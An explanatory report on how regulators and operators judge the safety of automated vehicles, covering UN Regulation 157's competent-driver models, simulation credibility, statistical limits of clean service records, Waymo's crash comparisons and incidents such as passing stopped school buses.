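1. **Noticing.** Cars wander a little within their lanes, so the driver ignores the other car until its centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. Recognising the risk then takes 0.4 seconds.
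2. **Delay.** Another 0.75 seconds pass before the driver starts to brake. The driver brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds.
3. **Braking.** The brakes take 0.6 seconds to reach 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s², on a road with good grip. The driver never steers.

A collision counts as preventable if the competent driver would avoid it, and the automated car must then avoid it too. All other collisions count as unpreventable, although the drafters expect automated cars to avoid some of them.

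The dividing line depends on the gap and the closing speed. Suppose the other car holds its speed, and measure the gap at the moment it leaves the 0.375-metre zone. For a closing speed $v$ in metres per second, the driver needs a gap of about

$$d = 1.15v + (0.6v - 0.46) + \frac{(v-2.28)^2}{15.2}$$

The first term is the distance closed before braking starts. The bracket is the distance closed while the brakes build up, which reduces the closing speed by 2.28 m/s. The last term is the distance closed at full braking. The formula holds for the closing speeds below.

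| Closing speed | Smallest preventable gap |
|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 4.4 m |
| 20 km/h | 10.0 m |
| 30 km/h | 16.5 m |
| 40 km/h | 24.1 m |
| 50 km/h | 32.7 m |

An automated car is travelling at 60 km/h when another car cuts in ahead at 30 km/h. If the gap is 20 metres, the simulated driver closes 9.6 metres of it before braking, 4.5 metres while the braking force builds up and 2.4 metres at full force. That leaves 3.5 metres to spare, so the collision is preventable. If the gap is 14 metres, only 4.4 metres remain when braking starts. The collision is then unpreventable, because the cars touch just before the brakes reach full force, at a closing speed of about 22 km/h.

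The second simulated driver brakes in proportion to the danger, at up to 4 m/s² when the risk is distant and up to 6 m/s² when a collision is close. Its reaction time is also 0.75 seconds, but in a cut-in it starts to react once the two cars' predicted paths conflict and the gap is too short for comfortable braking, without waiting for the other car to leave a zone. If the other car drifts steadily at 1 m/s from the middle of its lane, this driver brakes about 0.8 seconds earlier than the first one. In the 14-metre case, even its gentler braking would then prevent the collision, so the regulation's two models of a competent driver give different results for the same cut-in.

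The main text of the regulation also has a binding cut-in formula, which has the same form as the European Commission's but allows the car an extra tenth of a second. At a closing speed of 30 km/h, the automated car must avoid the collision if the gap exceeds 8.7 metres once the other car's tyre is 30 cm inside the automated car's lane. With a lane 3.5 metres wide, a car 1.8 metres wide and the same sideways drift, it must avoid a collision in the 20-metre cut-in but not in the 14-metre one. It must also avoid one in a 16-metre cut-in, where the first simulated driver would crash, so at that drift speed the binding rule is slightly stricter than a standard based on that driver.

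### From 60 to 130 km/h

The original regulation, which came into force on 22 January 2021 according to the United Nations treaty record, capped these systems at 60 km/h as a first step, which in practice limited them to slow motorway traffic. Germany had proposed a cap of 130 km/h in September 2020, before the regulation applied. Session records on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, show that most of the countries that spoke broadly supported the proposal. Switzerland objected that the increase would be counterproductive because it was already reviewing its traffic rules on the basis of 60 km/h. The higher cap took effect in January 2023. The trade publication Driving Vision News reported that it built on experience in various countries, although they had had little time to gain that experience.

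A manufacturer that declares a top speed above 60 km/h must show that the car can change lanes during an emergency stop procedure, so that it does not have to stop in fast traffic. The minimum sensor range also rises with speed, from 46 metres at 60 km/h to 90 metres at 100 km/h and 150 metres at 130 km/h. During the track tests, examiners check that the car detects road users at the declared distance.

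These distances come from a stopping calculation that assumes braking at 5 m/s². Braking from 130 km/h at that rate takes about 130 metres, which leaves 20 metres, or just over half a second, for the car to react. The first simulated driver needs 1.15 seconds, so the higher cap relies on the car reacting faster than the driver it is compared with. On slippery roads, where the car may not be able to brake that hard, it has to lower its own maximum speed, and the manufacturer must demonstrate how it does so.

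Up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. Above 60 km/h, it only has to adopt strategies that reduce the chance of a collision. Pedestrians are barred from these roads, which the drafters could cite in defence of the weaker duty, but it is foreseeable that someone will get out of a broken-down car. The car must still be able to stop for a road user standing in its lane at any speed it is allowed to drive.

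### What examiners ask for

Under Regulation 157, examiners carry out or witness track tests with stationary cars, motorcycles and pedestrian dummies, blocked lanes, cut-ins and a lead vehicle that brakes at 6 m/s² or more. The examiners choose the speeds, positions and timing, and the pass criteria apply to any combination of values within the system's declared range. This partly answers the complaint that developers can tune a car to a known list of tests. The tests must include cut-ins that require braking harder than 5 m/s². They must also cover some collisions that the car cannot avoid, to check that it doesn't give up control. A drive on public roads follows the track tests.

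Simulation can supplement these physical tests but not replace them. Manufacturers may use it to support their safety case (the documented argument that the vehicle is safe), particularly for situations that are hard to stage. To do so, they have to compare its results with physical tests and show that it is valid for the scenario. The authority may check the simulator against results from its own track or road tests.

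*Investigating the Role of Simulation in the Approval Process of Automated Vehicles* (Hartmann, Bahn and colleagues, 2025) lists the five properties that the European Commission's 2022 regulation uses to judge whether a simulation is credible. They are capability (what it can model, and with what risks), accuracy (how well it reproduces the target data), correctness (how sound its data and algorithms are), usability (what training its users need) and fitness for purpose. Manufacturers must document that their validation data cover the functions being simulated, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that the regulation gives no criteria for showing this. Two manufacturers could therefore do very different amounts of track testing and both call their brake models validated.

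The pending UN Regulation 185 has a wider scope but fewer numerical requirements. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The objection period set by the United Nations notice runs until the end of January 2027, although UN News expected the regulation to take effect within about a month of the June vote. A twin text, the Global Technical Regulation, extends the same approach to countries with other certification systems, such as the United States. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft of this twin text sets no single performance figure that a vehicle must reach.

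| | UN Regulation 157 | EU Regulation 2022/1426 | UN Regulation 185 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status, December 2026 | In force | In force, amended in 2026 | Pending |
| Simulation | Supports the safety case; cannot replace the physical tests | Must be credible on five properties; cannot stand alone | Must meet credibility criteria |
| Track tests | Listed situations, with values chosen by the authority | Minimum set, including cut-ins | Required, with few fixed pass marks |
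| Road tests | Required | Include junctions and roundabouts | Real-world trials |
| Declared domain | Motorway-type roads, up to 130 km/h | Set by the manufacturer; the vehicle detects its boundaries | Set by the manufacturer |

China's representative told the UN working party that the country's regulation builds on the draft global text with more detailed provisions. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the UN rules but warned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) against treating them as "the definitive validation of this technology".

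### Approving the place as well as the vehicle

A car can drive competently in general and still be unsuited to a particular junction. Germany therefore approves driverless vehicles in two stages, as Hartmann and colleagues describe. The federal vehicle authority first approves the vehicle, including its ODD. The applicant then needs a permit for a specific operating area, with its own conditions, such as time of day. The responsible state authority coordinates this permit with local authorities. The authorities must check that the ODD covers what the area contains and the conditions that could occur there, such as weather predicted from local statistics. As of September 2025, every such vehicle in Germany was still running on a test licence with a safety driver on board.

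Simulation is already used to some extent in approving vehicles, but not yet in approving the areas where they operate. The German government's 2024 catalogue for assessing an area does not mention it. Hartmann and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center want to add it because checking a large area by driving through it is slow and expensive. They are trying out their method on a freight site in Bremen, where automated lorries are to carry containers along two routes of about 3 kilometres each.

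One way to compare sets of sensors is to build a virtual copy of the routes from OpenStreetMap data, fill it with generated traffic, and drive a generic vehicle through it with each set. The simulator counts how many camera pixels, lidar points and radar points fall on each road user, and treats the road user as detectable if the counts exceed a threshold. In principle, this could reveal a bend where a hedge hides cyclists from a low-mounted lidar.

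The team assumed the thresholds, and the results depend heavily on them. It also assumed that the vehicle's software makes the best possible use of its sensor data, reasoning that the vehicle approval has already tested the software. The method can therefore rule out places where the sensors could not detect someone in time, but it cannot show that a real car would recognise that person. The Bremen site is also an easy case, with low speeds and mostly professional drivers.

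### Whose competence?

Critics of the competent-driver standard ask which driver the regulators have in mind. Regulation 157 gives no sources for the figures in its first model. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) compared both models with real people in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*. They used 38 cut-ins in which the driver had braked and narrowly avoided a crash, taken from a large American study of more than 3,000 volunteers' everyday driving. They reconstructed the vehicles' movements from video, removed the driver's braking and let each model react instead. With no reaction, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a collision.

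The first model braked later than the real driver in 27 of the 34 cases in which it braked, and it crashed three times. Its median delay relative to the drivers was half a second. In all three crashes the other car moved sideways quickly, but the model takes the same 1.15 seconds whether a car drifts over or swerves. The second model never crashed, but it braked earlier than the driver in 28 of the 38 cases, with a median lead of 0.7 seconds. In one case it braked for a car two lanes away.

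The sample makes the human drivers look somewhat better than they were, because it includes only events in which they avoided a crash. The effect is probably small, since only three of the 685 events in the initial selection were crashes. The volunteers were undistracted but otherwise ordinary drivers, not chosen for their skill, so a model of a competent driver should do at least as well as they did.

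A model that brakes too late puts people at risk, because automated cars are then excused for collisions that ordinary drivers avoid. If the model brakes too early, manufacturers are held responsible for collisions that no careful driver could have prevented. Olleja and colleagues propose making both models respond to the urgency of the situation, and testing them on crashes as well as near-crashes before any regulation relies on them.

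Regulators can reply that the models are only guidance, and that the general duty to prevent any avoidable collision applies regardless. The new UN rules also move away from prescribed models. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed change to the rules' guidance that would make the competent and careful driver a general concept. Each manufacturer would explain how it had applied the concept, and no method would be presumed better than another. This would avoid writing a flawed driver model into law, but it would let manufacturers choose the driver their systems have to match. An authority would need considerable expertise to notice that a company had chosen a driver with slow reactions.

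### Foreseeable to whom?

A collision counts against the car only if it was foreseeable, and the simulated drivers cover only three situations, all involving other vehicles. Their braking figures are based on a road friction of 1.0, meaning a dry road with excellent grip. The regulation requires the test surface to have enough grip for the car to achieve the expected result. That is sensible if the examiner wants to test the software, but a car can then pass every track test without braking on a slippery surface such as wet leaves.

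Beyond these situations, the regulation names roadworks, bad weather and a load falling from a lorry as events likely enough for the car to plan for, usually by asking the driver to take over. Authorities can add scenarios such as a wrong-way driver, worn lane markings or a police officer directing traffic. For conditions that nobody tests, the manufacturer has to convince an auditor that the car stays under control. Much of the protection in unscripted conditions therefore depends on the audit, and on which conditions the auditor thinks to ask about. The standard works best on motorways, where there are few kinds of road user. In a city, a list of foreseeable events would be much longer and much easier to dispute.

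Another objection is that such tests can miss failures no human driver would make. An examiner can pass a learner after a short drive because people who can handle a roundabout can also be relied on to recognise a toppled scooter. A machine that can do the first may not be able to do the second. It may respond better than a person whenever another car cuts in, yet brake hard for a shadow, and a test designed around human weaknesses, such as slow reactions, would not reveal the fault. The objection also applies to staged driving tests for automated cars, such as those developed at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track.

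Regulation 157 includes some tests with no equivalent for human learners. The car has to drive up to a manhole cover or a small branch without braking harder than 5 m/s². A single perception error should not be enough to create a hazard. The manufacturer must also show that the system is no riskier than manual driving, overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. Fewer rear-end collisions could not offset a new kind of crash, provided that somebody had listed the new kind as a scenario. Comparing crash rates with those of human drivers would catch unlisted failures too, but only once the cars are in service.

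This objection seems the most damaging of the three. Better data can improve a driver model, and authorities can add scenarios to a list, but studying human driving will not reveal how a neural network fails. The standard can still serve as a minimum, since a car that crashes where a competent driver would not is clearly unfit for that road. But passing the test is weaker evidence of competence for a car than for a person.

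### Machines with no human counterpart

The standard transfers poorly to drones and small ground robots. A self-driving car takes over a task that millions of licensed people perform under the same traffic rules, in vehicles with similar brakes and views of the road, so researchers can measure how those people react and how often they crash. A knee-high delivery robot travelling along a pavement has no equivalent human driver on board, so researchers have no ordinary driver's reactions to use in deciding which collisions were preventable.

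Possible substitutes for the competent driver set conflicting standards. A pedestrian can stop within a step or two and make eye contact, so a robot held to that standard would fail often. A mobility scooter rider uses a vehicle similar to the robot but sits much higher and can see over a parked car's bonnet. A remote operator watches through the robot's cameras with a delay and a restricted view, so using that standard would allow collisions that someone on the spot could easily avoid. For drones, the obvious comparison is a skilled remote pilot, who has trouble judging the distance to a thin branch from the ground. A drone with good sensors might do better than the pilot and still be too dangerous to fly near people.

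The vehicle categories in UN Regulation 185 do not include delivery robots. GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that UN expert groups concluded that delivery robots and urban shuttles may need a category of their own. A new category would settle which rules apply to a delivery robot, but its drafters would still have to decide how well the robot must perform, and they would have no competent driver to compare it with.

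## The view that limits should be widened step by step on the service record

Many operators would base the limits on how often a machine hurts someone, which they can count even for a delivery robot that may have no competent driver to compare it with. They argue that no set of tests contains everything a machine will meet in an open environment, so it should start where little can go wrong, at low speed, in a small area and in good weather. The operator then measures the harm per mile or per hour and relaxes the limits as long as the record stays good.

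*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes widening limits step by step, based on the service record, as common practice for new types of autonomous vehicle. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in American cities, announced in October that it would add nearly 250 square miles across five metropolitan areas within about a week. In Las Vegas, where its service area was 24 square miles, it gave existing riders access to the airport before opening the service to everyone.

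### What a clean record shows

Suppose a machine fails in a fraction $p$ of its trials, and the trials are independent. The chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If the true failure rate were above this bound, a clean run of that length would happen less than one time in twenty.

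| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 24 | 12% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The humanoid's twelve successful stops at Siemens are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%. For long records with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is close to $3/n$, so halving it takes twice as many trials. A single failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, so the operator needs nearly 60% more trials to support the same claim.

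The formula also holds only if the trials resemble future use and the machine stays the same. A team that drives a robot past the same box on the same dry floor 59 times learns a lot about that box and floor, but hasn't shown that the robot fails less than 5% of the time on a pavement.

### RAND's 275 million miles

The same reasoning applies to miles driven. In 2016 researchers at RAND, an American policy research group, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on the roads in 2013, or about 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour day and night would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. At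 the time, the most experienced developer had logged about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

Injuries are far more common than deaths, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the corresponding distance is about 3.9 million miles. An operator can therefore estimate its injury rate long before its death rate.

Waymo's fleet had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance RAND calculated. That doesn't answer RAND's question, because the calculation assumes one unchanged system and no deaths. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Waymo considers its mileage too low to compare fatal crashes separately.

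Evidence from before the car is on the road can shorten the distance. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, give a figure of 69 million miles for an assessor who is already 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than the target. In the worst case compatible with that belief, the remaining 10% of the probability sits just above the target rate. The odds in the car's favour then start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. The two possible fatality rates differ by about 1.08 per 100 million miles, so this takes

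$$\frac{\ln(19/9)}{1.08 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 69 \text{ million miles}$$

The distance is shorter only because of the assessor's initial 90%, which must be based on evidence other than the service record, such as design analysis and tests. Someone who doubts that figure has no reason to accept the shorter distance.

Small fleets take longer to gather enough evidence of safety. Suppose a university runs 20 delivery robots for eight hours a day and wants to show that they injure someone less than once per 100,000 hours of operation. It would need about 300,000 hours without an injury, which would take more than five years.

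### When to stop testing scenarios

Such numbers make scripted tests attractive, since a tester can stage a hundred dangerous cut-ins in the time it takes to meet one on the road. But Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* that nobody has a sound statistical rule for when to stop. There are too many combinations of speed, position and weather to test them all, so testers divide the possibilities into categories and measure how many they have covered. The choice of categories is partly arbitrary, and testers can't work out how often the car will crash even from full coverage.

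Finding many faults doesn't show that a vehicle is safe enough for wider limits either. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of IBM software in which over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing such faults makes little difference to safety. For example, a car might fail in one of every 100 roundabouts at night, which make up 0.1% of the scenarios it meets, and in one of every 10,000 ordinary car-following scenarios, which make up 90%. The roundabout fault looks much worse in testing, but the car-following fault causes nine times as many failures.

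They propose measuring the probability of failure per scenario, where the scenario is drawn at random from the mix the car will actually meet. If $w_i$ is the share of category $i$ in that mix and $\theta_i$ is the car's failure rate within it, the overall probability is

$$\theta = \sum_i w_i\theta_i$$

The risk the assessor is willing to accept would then determine the stopping rule. If that risk is one failure per 1,000 scenarios, 2,995 randomly drawn scenarios without a failure would be enough for 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher.

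Staged scenarios are better for finding some faults, and ordinary driving is better for finding others. Suppose a tester divides the tests equally among 100 categories of scenario. A category that makes up 0.1% of driving gets 1% of the tests, ten times its share on the road, so staged testing is more likely to reveal a fault there. Ordinary driving is more likely to reveal a fault in a category that makes up 20% of driving, because that category also gets only 1% of the tests.

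Simulated scenarios need a further check, and Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing their failure rate with the rate on the road. In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated ones (2.25%). The simulator passes if there is 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than two percentage points. The first simulator reaches only 83% confidence and fails, while an improved one with 58 near misses passes. They warn that the rates can be similar even when the failures are quite different, and that a bad simulator could pass if the road sample is small and contains no failures.

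The weak point of the proposal is the mix of scenarios. Zhao and colleagues list two unsolved problems: how to estimate the mix and how to update it as roads and roadworks change. In an open environment, the tester doesn't know the shares $w_i$, and some categories will be missing from the list. Driving there samples the real mix without anyone having to specify it, which is the best argument for relying on the service record.

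### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo's comparison covers its 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and injuries to anyone involved, inside or outside the car. The table gives rates per million miles. The 95% intervals come from applying Waymo's stated method, an exact Poisson calculation, to its totals.

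| Outcome | Waymo | 95% interval | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.002–0.03 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 0.58–0.78 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 0.23–0.37 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The first row is based on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Even the top of the interval is far below the benchmark, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

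The benchmark comes from police-reported crashes and official mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties. Waymo weights it towards the areas where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. For injuries, it also assumes that people don't report 32% of crashes to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

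The reduction varies by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, from an expected 404 to 15. Front-to-rear crashes fell by only 48%, from 169 to 88, and make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes.

The city figures show that a clean record can easily mislead. In Atlanta, Waymo reports 100% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, because it had none in 8.6 million miles. With no crashes over that distance, the upper bound on its rate is about 0.35 per million miles, which is higher than the human rate of 0.22. Human drivers with Atlanta's average rate would have had about a 15% chance of no such crashes over the same distance.

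The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a vehicle can beat it without meeting the competent-driver standard. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers too, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. Insurance claims provide a partial substitute. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than recent human-driven cars with modern driver assistance. Some of the people driving those newer cars are still bad drivers, but old brakes and missing safety features can't explain the difference.

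Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, where the company says it has driven too few miles to compare. None of the five metropolitan areas gets much snow, and the figures don't adjust for time of day. The record is strong evidence about surface streets in those mostly warm areas, but very little evidence about icy freeways.

### Other operators and outside checks

Waymo chose the methods behind those figures, although it publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers took the crash reports that companies must file with the federal road safety regulator and removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes. They judged that a reasonable person would have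 reported only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police.

Over about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, Waymo had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same places. It had 81% fewer injury crashes, close to the 82% that Waymo itself calculated for a longer period. The two teams processed the reports differently and got similar results, so the result is less likely to depend on one team's choices.

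Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. A good record in one city therefore does not reliably predict how large the benefit will be in the next.

IIHS's main criticism is that companies must report crashes but not miles. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. The institute counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, a rival robotaxi company, and 10 for Amazon's Zoox, but could not calculate a crash rate for either without mileage. A regulator that wanted to widen limits based on the service record would have the necessary figures only for Waymo.

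An older study, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), did have mileage for Cruise, from filings with California's regulators. It compared crash rates in San Francisco, where Cruise had driven about half a million driverless miles in its pilot and a quarter of a million in its later service. Cruise's crash rate was higher than Waymo's over about a million miles. The samples are small, but the difference is a reason not to credit one company's controller with another's record, even on the same streets.

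Because mileage data are missing, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all reporting companies. If intersection crashes make up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers, the cars are relatively good at intersections. The method can't show whether a company's cars crash too often overall, since a fleet could have twice as many crashes of every type and keep the same mix.

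Hawkins (2026) reported that some safety advocates also call Waymo's data incomplete. Crash rates don't include cases where a taxi blocks an ambulance without touching anything, however much harm the delay does.

### Widening a limit corner by corner

*Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge* (Hoffmann, Sagmeister and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how a racing team from the Technical University of Munich widened a physical limit. The team had two months to prepare a driverless 550-horsepower car for a competition on Abu Dhabi's Formula 1 circuit.

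They first tested the anti-lock brakes and traction control, the systems that would catch a mistake. They ran these tests on straights and in turns with large runoff areas, where a car that slides off has room to stop, and gradually increased the acceleration. Then they raised the car's target acceleration in small steps, starting in slow corners and in turns with large runoff areas. Before each day on the track, they ran the whole programme in simulation so that they would notice when the real car behaved differently.

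The team divided the track into cells and gave each a multiplier for the general acceleration limit, because grip on a racetrack commonly varies by 50% from place to place. If the general limit is 20 m/s² and a cell's multiplier is 0.7, the car may use 14 m/s² there. In a bend with a radius of 50 metres, that lowers the top speed from 31.6 to 26.5 m/s. The team set lower multipliers away from the usual racing line, where it had less data and expected more debris. It also allowed for cold tyres. Raising the limit in small steps wasted track time, but larger steps risked losing the car, so the working brakes and traction control helped the team raise it faster.

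By the end, the car reached about 70 m/s (250 km/h) and lapped within 10% of a professional driver's time. But in the competition it hit another car while trying to overtake. The software had expected the opponent to brake later than it did. The team had also practised overtaking at gradually increasing speeds, but this gave less protection than gradual increases did for grip. Grip at 18 m/s² is a good guide to grip at 19, but an opponent may behave differently in the eleventh overtake than in the first ten. The same problem probably applies on a pavement, where an operator can raise a robot's speed by 1 km/h at a time but can't control how gradually it is exposed to children.

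Bishop and colleagues propose calculating the steps for a whole fleet from a "confidence horizon", the amount of further driving over which the chance of an accident stays below an agreed level. Accident-free driving extends the horizon, and a larger fleet uses it up faster. If the horizon is 10 million miles and each car drives 50,000 miles a year, 100 cars can run for two years before the operator has to reassess, but 1,000 cars reach that point in about ten weeks. An operator can therefore control the risk by adjusting how fast the fleet grows.

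The method suits some machines better than others. Bishop and colleagues contrast a lorry doing a limited task in the protected setting of an open-face mine with a car sold to millions of people for use on any road. The mine's owner controls most of the conditions the lorry will face next year, whereas the car's manufacturer controls almost none of the conditions its cars will face.

### Whether an old record covers new conditions

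Widening the limits exposes the machine to conditions that its service record doesn't cover. A car that has only driven at up to 50 km/h has never had to stop from 100 km/h, which takes four times the braking distance. The record may also come from older software. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues objected that the miles have to be driven again after each change to the planning software, and most of Waymo's comparison pools every release since the service began. Waymo answers that most of the miles are recent and that splitting them by release would leave too few for firm conclusions. Before approving a release, it also requires the software to meet separate acceptance criteria, and it later uses the crash record to check whether those criteria work.

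Discarding all the old evidence would be wasteful. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculate how much of it an assessor can keep. In their example, a car has driven in a city through winter without a failure and is about to drive through summer, with no changes to the car. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. The assessor also starts out 80% confident that the car fails in fewer than one in 10,000 scenarios in each season.

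They then look for the least favourable set of beliefs that fits these figures. Under those beliefs, 1,000 clean winter scenarios count for as much as about 120 clean summer ones. If the car already has 200 clean summer scenarios, adding the 1,000 winter ones raises confidence from 84% to 90% that it fails in fewer than one in 1,000 scenarios. Further winter driving adds less and less confidence, because it can't remove the doubt about whether the two seasons are comparable.

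Counting the evidence at an eighth of its value is a steep discount, since it comes from the same car in the same streets and the example moves from harder conditions to easier ones. Operators who widen limits usually move to harder conditions, from summer to winter or from city streets to freeways. An assessor then has no good reason to believe the new conditions are no worse, so the old record supports much less. This framework leaves software changes to future work, although *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes related methods for vehicles that have probably improved.

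### Severe harm shows late

The most serious injuries are the slowest to appear in the service record. Suppose a new software release causes deaths at three times the rate of human drivers. It would cause about one death per 31 million miles, and the chance of driving that far without a death is more than one in three. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet would cover that distance in under eight weeks. By then the operator might have taken the clean record as a reason to add more cars.

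An operator can tighten limits again, as Waymo's recalls and loss of freeway access show, but by then people may have been hurt. The racing team learned on a closed circuit, in corners chosen for their runoff areas. When an operator learns on a public street, pedestrians and cyclists bear part of the risk without being asked whether they accept it.

Supporters reply that waiting also leads to deaths, because human drivers go on having fatal crashes. Waymo cites a later RAND study which found that introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This is a good argument for a controller with Waymo's record, but a much weaker one for a new company's first car, because the study assumes the cars are already safer than human drivers and a new company has no record to show that.

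Small first steps limit how much harm an unsafe controller can do, but they also slow down how quickly operators learn whether it is safe. Operators therefore also count near misses and the times a human driver has to take over. Bishop and colleagues regard the link between such events and accidents as a major open problem. If near misses in a car park are a poor guide to the risk of a death on a freeway, a fall in their number does not justify allowing the car onto freeways.

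## Whether unsafe conduct without a collision is a safety failure

In November 2026 Waymo lost access to California's freeways after its cars had repeatedly driven into closed lanes, apparently without hitting anyone. Crash rates exclude such events. A regulator that counts them as safety failures can act long before there is enough data on deaths to judge safety, but it may also restrict a machine that would have harmed nobody.

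### Seven candidate failures

The table lists outcomes and conduct that someone might count against a controller, each with a test an investigator could apply to logs or video. The verdicts follow from each view's reasoning, though some supporters of a view may disagree with them.

| Candidate failure | Measurable test | Calculated limits | Competent driver | Service record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
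| Contact | The machine touches a person, vehicle or object | Only without a proper response | If foreseeable and preventable | Yes, often regardless of fault |
| Loss of control | It slides, tips or leaves its commanded path by more than a set distance | If grip or braking falls below the assumed value | If a careful driver would have kept control | Only if harm follows |
| Too little clearance | The smallest gap in the run is below a set distance | Only without a proper response | If it breaks a distance rule or endangers someone | As an early warning |
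| Breach of a traffic rule or closure | It passes an extended stop arm or crosses a line of cones | Only for rules about right of way | Yes | As an early warning |
| Leaving the declared conditions | Speed, place or weather is outside the ODD and the machine drives on | Yes | Yes | Only if harm follows |
| Blocking the way | It stands in a lane or an ambulance's path for longer than a set time | No | If a careful driver would have moved | Seldom, because crash rates omit it |
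| Takeover | A human ends autonomous control | No | Not if the human had enough warning | As an early warning |

The views differ even when a vehicle hits someone. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck and injured a child near a school in Santa Monica. The crash led the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, to open an investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). In a service record this is an injury crash, whoever was at fault, whereas supporters of the other two views would first ask whether the car had responded as it should.

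Loss of control may do no harm if nothing is nearby to hit, but it shows that an operating limit was too loose for the surface. After a defect involving flooded roads, Waymo tightened its cars' weather limits and updated their maps while it worked on a permanent remedy. Every affected car had the interim update by 20 April 2026, according to NHTSA.

Takeovers are easy to count, but the count is hard to interpret because it depends on the operator as well as the controller. A nervous operator takes over more often than a trusting one, and a fleet with nobody ready to take over has a rate of zero. A falling rate could therefore mean that the controller has improved or that its operators have stopped paying attention.

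### Stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a driverless Waymo car approached such a bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and continued down the other side. There was no crash. NHTSA, the regulator, learned of the incident from a media report and opened an investigation in October, which it describes in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the investigators thought similar incidents had very likely occurred.

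In a recall filing that December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the fault to a feature meant to keep its cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August had changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After the change, the software could wrongly infer that a car waiting for a school bus was obstructing the bus, and the car would drive on to clear the way. The feature was older than the release and had not caused this behaviour before, so Waymo had no warning of it from millions of earlier miles.

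Waymo's engineers noticed the rise in such events in October, and the company installed a fix on all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. In December, its safety board decided on a recall after reviewing information that included how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. It said the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. The Austin school district counted 19 illegal passes in its area alone. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* quotes a letter saying that in one of them the car went by "while the student was still in the road".

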